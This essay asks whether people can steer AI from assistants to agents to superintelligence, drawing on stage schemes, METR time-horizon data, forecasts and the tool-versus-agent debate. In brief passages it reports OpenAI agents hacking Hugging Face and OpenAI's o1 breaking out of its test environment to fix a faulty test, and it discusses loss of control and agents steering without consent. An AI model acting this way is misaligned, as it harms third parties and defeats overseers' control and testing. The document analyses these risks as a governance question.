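# Can People Steer AI Development from Assistants to Agents to Superintelligence?

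## What it means to steer AI development

Steering AI development means deliberately changing which artificial intelligence (AI) systems people build, how capable and independent they are, and when they arrive. AI's trajectory is the sequence of systems that people build. In a few years it has gone from chatbots that answer questions to programs that work alone for hours. Some of the largest technology companies now openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Das reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (2025) that both Meta and Microsoft had teams devoted to it by November 2025. Developers and their critics disagree about whether anyone can guide this trajectory, or whether engineering and competition will determine it regardless.

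### Assistants, agents and superintelligence

An assistant responds to one request at a time and leaves it to the user to act on the response. An agent receives a goal and takes many steps towards it without anyone approving each one, using tools such as a browser, a database, or a program for running code. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

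Suppose a doctor wants to review the clinical literature on whether a drug prevents second strokes, which means finding every trial, discarding the bad ones and pooling the results of the rest. With an assistant, she asks for search terms, runs the search herself, pastes in abstracts in batches and asks what each trial measured. She decides which trials count. With an agent, she provides the question and the rules for including a trial, and the agent searches the databases, screens a few thousand abstracts, extracts the figures, runs the statistics and returns a draft. It makes several hundred small decisions along the way that she never sees. A superintelligence would do all of this better than the best review team, and might also point out a flaw common to all the trials that no statistician had spotted. She could check the agent's work by redoing a sample of it, but she might be unable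 to follow the superintelligence's reasoning at all, and would have to trust its answer or wait for a new trial to test it.

Assistants and agents differ in degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, place systems on seven scales: how well a system represents its surroundings, pursues goals, assigns expected values to possible actions, chooses among them, plans and monitors itself, learns when results differ from expectations, and does all this without outside intervention. A robotic vacuum cleaner scores low but still has some claim to be an agent. Current AI agents score much higher, although people still set most of their final goals, leaving them to choose only sub-goals and plans.

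Superintelligence describes a system's competence rather than its independence, so in principle someone could build a superintelligent assistant that only answers questions. Some formal frameworks treat assistants, agents and superintelligence as successive stages, but the definitions don't require that order. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which condenses a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, also separates competence from independence by splitting artificial general intelligence (AGI) into autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre sees the danger in systems where all three are high.

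Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. A US government document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

### What makes capability grow

Developers make models more capable by using more compute (the computing power that goes into training or running a model), better algorithms that get more out of the same compute, and more or better data. They also train models by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where someone can define success clearly, as in a board game. Chai and Railton recount that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, reached championship level at chess and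 Go by playing against itself, and that its developers argued it got better as they took human input away.

All of this takes research labour, and AI now supplies part of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in its stock-market filing that every new Claude speeds up work on its successor, and that Claude produced more than 90% of the code contributed to the company's codebase in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). These are the company's own figures, meant for investors, and writing code is only part of research, since someone still has to decide what is worth trying.

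People could restrict any of these inputs, but capability can still grow if only one is limited. Das reported OpenAI's November 2025 claim that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. If anything like that rate continues, a spending limit will constrain developers less each year unless someone lowers it.

### Three tests of steering

Everyone who pays for a chatbot or builds a power station affects how AI develops, but very few of them steer it. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay about the forces that shape long-run history, uses the term "deliberate steering" only for efforts on behalf of large-scale preferences, made with enough foresight to anticipate how other forces will respond. It gives factory farming as an example of influence without steering. Many people preferred to eat meat, and markets combined those preferences into a system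 that many find repugnant. The essay names poor understanding of the long run, short-term priorities and failures of coordination as the main obstacles to steering.

For a choice to count as steering it has to pass three tests:

- Difference: the outcome would have been different had people chosen otherwise.
- Direction: the outcome moved the way they intended.
- Duration: the effect lasts.

An effect can reasonably be called lasting if it survives the obvious responses, such as lawsuits, workarounds and rivals catching up. There is no fixed period it has to last.

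Local data-centre moratoria are a good first case because they are so common. At least 100 localities had approved pauses by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). In November 2026, the supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia, the centre of the American industry, voted to pause approvals of data centres and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

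Some of these measures restrain very little. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) describes a 120-day pause in Pima County, Arizona, that leaves out the two projects residents complained about, and a proposed pause in Guilford County, North Carolina, where nobody had applied to build a data center. Pauses may also end early. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced their moratoria after developers sued, although many governments use the time to write permanent rules that could outlast the pause.

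Most opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water and pollution. A moratorium that keeps a data centre out of their area gives them what they wanted, so it may well steer land use in one county. But it looks close to failing the difference test as an attempt to steer AI. In Brookings's judgement, moratoria will neither slow the national momentum behind projects already under way nor stop demand for computing power. Loudoun County will be a much stronger test of that judgement than Guilford County could be.

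Delaying a training run acts on AI more directly. In November 2026, Anthropic moved pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur puts the delay at six weeks or more in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called it a precaution, not a response to any incident. Smaller research projects continue, and he said the company would extend the delay if the safety and security work was not satisfactory by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

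If Anthropic's account of its schedule is accurate, the delay passes the tests of difference and direction. It may not pass the test of duration, because Anthropic could make up the lost weeks later, or a rival could release an equally capable model in the meantime, in which case the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) would be where it would have been anyway. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, given that leading US developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is also roughly a tenth to a quarter of the six-to-12-month gap he estimates between American and Chinese models. The security work may have a more lasting effect. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and those repairs would remain useful even if the company made up the time.

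A ban that moves work abroad can pass the tests of difference and duration and still not be steering. Suppose a country forbids training runs above a certain size, and its developers move their staff and chips to a neighbour with looser rules. The ban has changed the outcome, perhaps for decades, but the government wanted less of this work and got the same work under less supervision. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, a free-market case against moratoria, Depp (2026) applies this reasoning to data centres, arguing that demand continues despite the prohibition, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere", along with its investment and accumulated knowledge.

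Mercer County, Kentucky, may be an example of such displacement within a single county. It passed a one-year moratorium on data centers in August 2026, while the small city of Burgin, which has no zoning rules, was considering whether to annex the farmland where a developer wanted to build, according to WVXU's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026). But moving takes time, so even a ban that developers can escape may delay them. And only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, according to *Keep the Future Human*, so governments able to control the chip supply could enforce a ban even on developers who move across the border.

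### Speed, order, kind and stopping point

People who agree that AI needs steering often want to steer different things. Speed is the most familiar of these, and Anthropic's delay is an attempt to steer it.

Order of arrival means which developments come first, for instance whether tools for monitoring a model's reasoning exist before the models that most need monitoring. Sambad English reports that Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities helps develop more powerful successors, and that Amodei has proposed an initial period of 60 to 90 days for such work. Such a wait slows research a little, but its purpose is to have developers examine one model before they make the next.

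What kind of system to build is a separate choice. Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, systems that may be extremely capable but never combine all three of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Finally, a stopping point is a level of capability that developers do not exceed, either permanently or until some condition is met. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.

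In practice, one of these choices can change without the others. A two-year pause followed by exactly the same systems would change only the speed of development. A rule against autonomous general-purpose systems could let narrow tools for drug discovery advance as fast as before. The aims can also conflict. If a careful developer slows down alone, a careless one may reach a dangerous capability first, which would make the order of development worse.

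Steering a field also differs from controlling one deployed system, which means being able to restrict it, correct it or switch it off. The doctor could have complete control of her review agent while the field headed somewhere that she and most other people would have voted against. Conversely, a government could hold all developers below some level of capability, and an agent below that level could still do serious damage, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times links that incident to the current fears about loss of control. *On the emergence of history's reins* includes AI agents among the entities that might end up doing the steering, with or without human consent. If AI systems gained that much influence, losing control of particular systems would mean losing the ability to steer the field.

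### The argument that people cannot steer

The argument against steering has four premises:

1. People will turn assistants into agents, because agents are more useful.
2. Agents will automate AI research, and progress will then outrun people's attempts to correct it.
3. No competitor can afford to hold back.
4. People cannot direct systems more capable than themselves.

It concludes from these that AI development will continue to superintelligence whatever people prefer, and that people will have no say in what happens afterwards.

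All of the premises deserve to be taken seriously. Chai and Railton illustrate the usefulness of agents with a driverless taxi, which would be worthless if the passenger had to specify every action. They add that systems learn by acting, so agency makes them more intelligent as well as more useful. The premise about automated research extends what Anthropic already reports about Claude. But it holds only if progress becomes so fast that the time between generations of AI is shorter than the time people need to find and fix a fault. The mathematics of self-improvement bears on whether that will happen.

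Keep the Future Human describes companies competing for a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output and states afraid that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. OpenAI nevertheless paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account, and Anthropic's delay followed. These episodes disprove the claim that competitors can never hold back while others continue, but not the weaker claim that none can do so for long. On directing more capable systems, OpenAI concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues what people intend, may be beyond their control if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

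How much people can steer AI development depends largely on which of the premises are true together. If only the premise about usefulness is true, agents will spread, but people will still decide how fast AI advances and where it stops. If AI research is also automated, developers and governments would have to act before the research loop outpaces them. If competition compels everyone to keep up but research stays slow enough, the field may go in a direction nobody wanted and still leave time to correct problems, as societies have done with many other industries.

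If instead competition is irresistible but people can direct superintelligence once it exists, whoever owns the first such system will do the steering, and the worry becomes concentrated power. If people cannot direct superintelligence but competitors can hold back, the outcome depends almost entirely on where development stops. Aguirre holds roughly this position. He accepts most of the argument's description of the race but rejects its conclusion because he thinks governments can cap the compute that developers use.

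Even together, the four premises don't quite show that people cannot steer AI development. Competition rules out restraint that would slow a developer down, but a developer afraid of falling behind can still choose between two designs that are equally quick to build. That choice might matter a great deal if one design is much easier to monitor than the other.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. He runs one of the companies competing to develop AI and considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, but he thinks people can choose a direction and slow down enough to keep to it.

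## Whether AI progress passes through stages

People often describe AI's future as a sequence in which chatbots lead to agents and agents to superintelligence. If AI had to follow that order, people could choose only how fast to go and where to stop. Several groups have published such sequences, but they use different criteria to order the steps.

### Four ways to order the steps

In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders showed their staff five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid invention; and organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation. PYMNTS adds that a reasoner should match someone with a doctorate and an agent should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI put its systems at level 1 and "on the cusp"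 of level 2. Each level describes a job, so moving up a level may mean more skill, more independence or both.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), grades AI systems by performance and separately classifies them as narrow or general. It compares their performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be much better at a few. Superintelligence is the top grade for a general system. In September 2023, ChatGPT was graded as emerging because it wrote short essays competently but did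 most other things less well.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. In their account, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people use.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders systems by what is left for the user to do. In its example, a user asks an agent to explain generative AI's effect on the American economy. The agent's model, tools and capability stay the same while the user takes one of five roles. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests searches. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs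 a signature. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, defines some milestones by what an AI company would give up to keep using AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later milestones. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

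### One system on four scales

The coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use are a good system to rate on these scales because OpenAI has published figures on their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

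These are agents on OpenAI's levels because they take actions, although they would struggle to meet the "several days" version of the definition. They also do a little of an innovator's work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that pre-training specialists developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that one specialist credited Codex with suggesting important ones. Staff still attributed most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models to people.

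It is unclear which level of DeepMind's scale the agents have reached. Their 46% success rate can't be converted into a percentile of skilled adults, and Morris and colleagues deliberately don't list the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. The agents' results were also very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Either "emerging" or "competent" seems defensible to me, depending on which tasks count.

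 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* has a related complaint.

That 2026 paper, which assesses definitions of AGI, concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully and that there are no set rules for revising the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, reports that they object to DeepMind's use of only two categories, "narrow" and "general". Their objection applies to an agent that is good at much of AI research but untested elsewhere, since it fits neither category well.

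On the scale of user roles, the stage varies from one user to the next. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Nobody can collaborate closely with 16 agents, so the researchers running that many were probably approvers or observers for most of them. A colleague running a single agent could have been a collaborator, even with the same model.

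Frontier coding agents appear to fall short of the AI Futures Project's first milestone, the Automated Coder, which would be worth giving up every software engineer to keep. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Few surveys come this close to testing a definition directly, though the comparison is inexact because OpenAI asked about whole teams, not just software engineers, and about only three months.

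| Scheme | Orders systems by | Where OpenAI's agents fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels | The job a system can do | Level 3 of 5, with some of level 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentile of skilled adults, across most tasks | Unclear, perhaps level 1 or 2 of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Varies with how each researcher uses them |
| AI Futures Project | What a company would give up to keep the AI | Probably below the first milestone |

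### A law, a description or a plan

If the stages were a law of AI development, some sequences would be impossible. DeepMind's performance grades have a fixed order only because a system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. A model could still jump from one grade straight to the top. Morris and colleagues expect progress between grades to be uneven, and think it might speed up sharply once a system can learn new skills.

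OpenAI's levels don't have even that guarantee, since an AI can aid invention without being able to act for several days. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was aiding invention in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Morris and colleagues grade it as superhuman but narrow. It's fair to object that OpenAI meant its levels for general systems, but those have gone through the early levels only once, mostly as language models, and one case isn't enough to show that the order was necessary.

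The milestones from coder to researcher are more plausibly a causal sequence. An AI that replaces a whole research staff has to write code, and better coding tools may help researchers build one. But OpenAI's agents already contribute some ideas while failing at much of the coding, so the two stages overlap.

OpenAI's list looks most like a company plan. Quartz reported that executives wrote it and could change it after feedback from employees, investors and the board. OpenAI intended to share the list with investors. It called the levels a work in progress in a post that the 311 Institute reproduces.

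Publishing a plan can make it more likely to happen. Staff learn which product comes next, investors learn what progress they are paying for, and competitors can aim at the same target. Researchers then write tests for the next level, and reinforcement learning improves the skills those tests measure. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI's list had this effect, and agents may be useful enough that developers would have built them anyway. But a different list could have led developers to prioritize different work. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as an essential general skill, and a company could have made that a separate level to reach before building agents that work for days.

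The order in which AI systems gain skills may matter more than the order of the stages. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. A system could gain both skills within a single level, so we couldn't tell from its level which came first.

### What the measurements can show

The best-known measurement of AI agents is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results. In its standard form, the chance *p* that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

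*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its human testers lack context, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the codebase might need much less.

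The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks, the estimate rose by 55% (METR, 2026), which implies about three and a half hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. For GPT-5, the range would be about one and a half to eight hours.

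The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original trend as doubling every four months. At that rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months. The slope could still be wrong if METR used stronger testers for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

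METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. The trend shows no distinct point at which assistants became agents. But equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in the first range could look like a new stage even though it partly reflects the choice of tasks.

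The task set also has an upper limit on what it can measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models did worse on the tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

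Other evidence on judgement is more favourable to the models. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. On eight tasks from real AI development, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the 24 human experts used for comparison, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the testers supplied the problems, and choosing a problem is a large part of what separates a researcher from a coder. Together, the two results suggest that models can show good judgement on a well-defined question before they can find a good question themselves.

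The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's version. The periods and versions differ, so the gap may not mean that progress has sped up. Outsiders also have incomplete data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone show no clear sign of faster progress, while Anthropic's unreleased models do.

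An index like this can show whether progress is speeding up, but no particular score marks when an AI system becomes an agent or a researcher. Lifland and colleagues have to estimate separately how much each extra point helps AI research, and they think each point has recently helped more than it used to. If so, the index could rise steadily while AI's practical effects accelerated.

### Half the time is a long way from every time

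An agent that succeeds half the time is a poor substitute for an employee. With *b* set to 1 for simplicity, the formula implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a four-hour horizon at 80% and one of about ten minutes at 99%. If horizons double every four months, models would reach 99% reliability on a given task a little over two years after reaching 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many additional, very short tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar.

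Repeated attempts close only part of the gap. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise a correct answer would complete about two-thirds of the tasks, however many times she retried.

How much reliability matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer with good automated tests can quickly discard failures, so an agent that succeeds half the time may save her a lot of time. The doctor reviewing stroke trials can't tell which half of her agent's reviews are wrong without redoing much of the work, so she is better off using the same model as an assistant.

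Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Evaluators would first run an agent alone, then add a little more human help in each round until it passed a chosen success threshold, and assign a level of autonomy based on how much help it needed. The level depends heavily on the threshold. At 40%, OpenAI's agents would count as fully autonomous on two-to-four-hour tasks taken together, but at 80% they would need help and so receive a lower level.

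In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses this gap to argue against forecasts of fast progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark, while real work is messier. OpenAI's figures support him on the present level of ability. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, while the best models were already close to METR's 16-hour ceiling in May. Part of the difference arises because METR bases its task lengths on people without context, who take longer. OpenAI's staff may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

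### Forecasts and what they forecast

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are often predicting different events. The most recent forecasts are for milestones in AI research, which could come well before AI can do most other jobs.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
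| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than he had thought; previously 2028 |

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case when it is only a serious possibility. Sceptics often require more of AI before they call it general. Morris and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, which requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. His proposed tests include understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A Superhuman AI Researcher could fail the cooking test, so someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date and still think AGI in Marcus's sense is far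 off.

The AI Futures Project has changed its own forecasts considerably. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and a faster trend, and partly because he decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. By August the group considered time horizons a weak guide to when the milestone would arrive, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

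The November forecast came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Its simpler extrapolations now predict a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and its main model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. These methods share much of the same recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

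The latest assessment of *AI 2027* uses the same estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts actual progress five months ahead of their scenario. However, they are assessing their own work on a single measure, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected.

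Both grades could be right. Lifland and colleagues grade the pace of progress at Anthropic, while Naam, who found Anthropic's published data too limited to use, grades the length of tasks at OpenAI. A company could speed up its research a great deal with agents that do thousands of short jobs but can't be trusted with a long one. *AI 2027* would then have predicted the acceleration correctly but not the kind of agent behind it.

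The group's 2027 date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, and they would be glad if a deliberate slowdown made it wrong.

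## Why assistants become agents, and whether they must

The first premise of the argument against steering is that people will turn assistants into agents because agents are more useful. Hardly anyone disputes this if it means only that agents will sell well. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody can keep powerful AI in an advisory role, because anyone who tries will end up with a worse system or lose to someone who didn't.

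### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that even very powerful AI could remain an adviser. The institute was a non-profit that wanted to give superintelligent agents safe goals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it had neglected an easier option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the driver.

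In Karnofsky's outline, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows its user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave execution out. Karnofsky suspected that all intelligence works in separable steps like these, though he wasn't highly confident.

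Language models partly support his view. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent inside a program that carries out its suggestions and returns the results. But this also means that anyone with access to the model can turn it into an agent by adding such a program.

Suppose a company wants to develop an antibiotic for a resistant infection. It has to find a weak point in the bacterium, design molecules to attack it, make and test them, discard the toxic ones and run trials in people. A tool AI could rank a million candidate molecules, and chemists would decide which to make. This would slow the work somewhat, since no molecule is made until a chemist reads the list. An engineer could turn the tool into an agent with only a short program that has an automated laboratory make and test the top ten molecules, adds the results to the data and runs the ranking again.

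Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a good tool would have to collect data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible advice, but a company that keeps removing human review in this way will eventually have an agent.

### Why agents might win

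The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents earn more than tool AIs because they act better, and become more intelligent because they learn better. Each step of the argument depends on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| People want results, and advice is only a substitute | Users don't need to exercise judgement along the way |
| Removing people makes a process faster | People account for much of the time it takes |
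| An agent can do whatever a tool can | The agent learns when to do nothing |
| Choosing its own data, computations and experiments makes a system more intelligent | Choosing well requires the power to act |
| Users of agents outcompete users of tools | Rules allow it, and accidents cost less than the agents earn |

The speed a company gains by removing people from a process depends on how much of the total time they take up. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of that time, removing it makes the process 1/(1 − *h*) times as fast. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in its decisions. Removing her would double the speed of those decisions. If she stays, improving the algorithm can at most double their speed.

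In the antibiotic programme, if a laboratory test takes ten days and a chemist's review takes one, removing the review makes each round only 10% faster. If robots cut the test to one day, removing the review doubles the speed. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as automation speeds up the other steps.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The case for removing people is unusually strong in chess, though, because the goal never changes and a lost game harms nobody.

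Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as intelligent as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. That may be true of performance, but it doesn't make agents as safe as tools, because an agent that can do more than answer questions can also do more harm.

His argument about learning has more substance. A system that chooses its own data may need far less of it. On one simple problem he cites, the number of examples needed to reach an error of *ε* falls from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*). Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the dose at which a molecule starts to kill human cells, to within 1% of the possible range. If she chooses doses at random, she might need about 100 tests. If she tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on, she needs seven. Real experiments are noisy,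 so she would save less in practice.

But the toxicologist gets that whole saving even if the AI only recommends each dose and she runs the test herself. Seven approvals take very little effort. Approval becomes impractical when a system learns from millions of actions, as AlphaGo did. It reached professional level at Go by learning to predict moves in human games, then superhuman level by playing itself. Nobody could have approved every move, but nobody needed to because the moves affected only a simulated board. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where a system must take a great many actions in the real world.

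Language models also learn a lot from a fixed body of text before anyone trains them to act. This seems to favour tools over agents, but a model that predicts text may learn to behave like the agents who wrote it. Gwern considered hidden planning inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book against building superintelligence. It argues that training models to be more effective makes them more like agents, whether or not developers intend it. It cites, among other examples, OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. OpenAI had trained o1 with rewards for solving problems, so the episode is better evidence about training with rewards than about training to predict text.

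Even an obedient tool could recommend that its owner use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. If the company asked its tool how to find an antibiotic as soon as possible, the honest answer might be to let the tool run the laboratory, though someone would still have to agree.

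### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to automate a full range of human tasks, including AI research, but argued that this didn't require a general-purpose agent. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many systems with bounded tasks, some of which build new services. One system might find a better training method and another might use it to build a translation service, so the collection improves without any one system rewriting itself. The translation service could contain extensive knowledge of chemistry and history but still only translate text.

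Some services would be agents, but with limited jobs. Developers could control what information each one receives, how much it remembers between tasks and how much computing power it uses. They could also have independently built services criticise one another's proposals.

Drexler's own examples include biomedical research. In the antibiotic programme, separate services would model the bacterium, design molecules, plan how to make them and look for side effects. Another would predict which plans people would object to. People would still decide how to spend the money and when to test on living subjects. The company might lose little capability this way, though separate services could miss connections that a single system would find.

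This design would be especially easy to turn into an agent. The services need coordinating, and another service can coordinate them. If that service also sets the next task, the company has something close to a general agent built from bounded parts. Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks people will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented". He hopes that powerful services will exist first and help people keep those agents under control.

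Developers have since built general-purpose models that do many of the jobs he expected separate systems to do, which counts against his forecast. His account of research has been more accurate, since AI now speeds up AI development mainly by doing many small tasks for human researchers.

### Scientist AI

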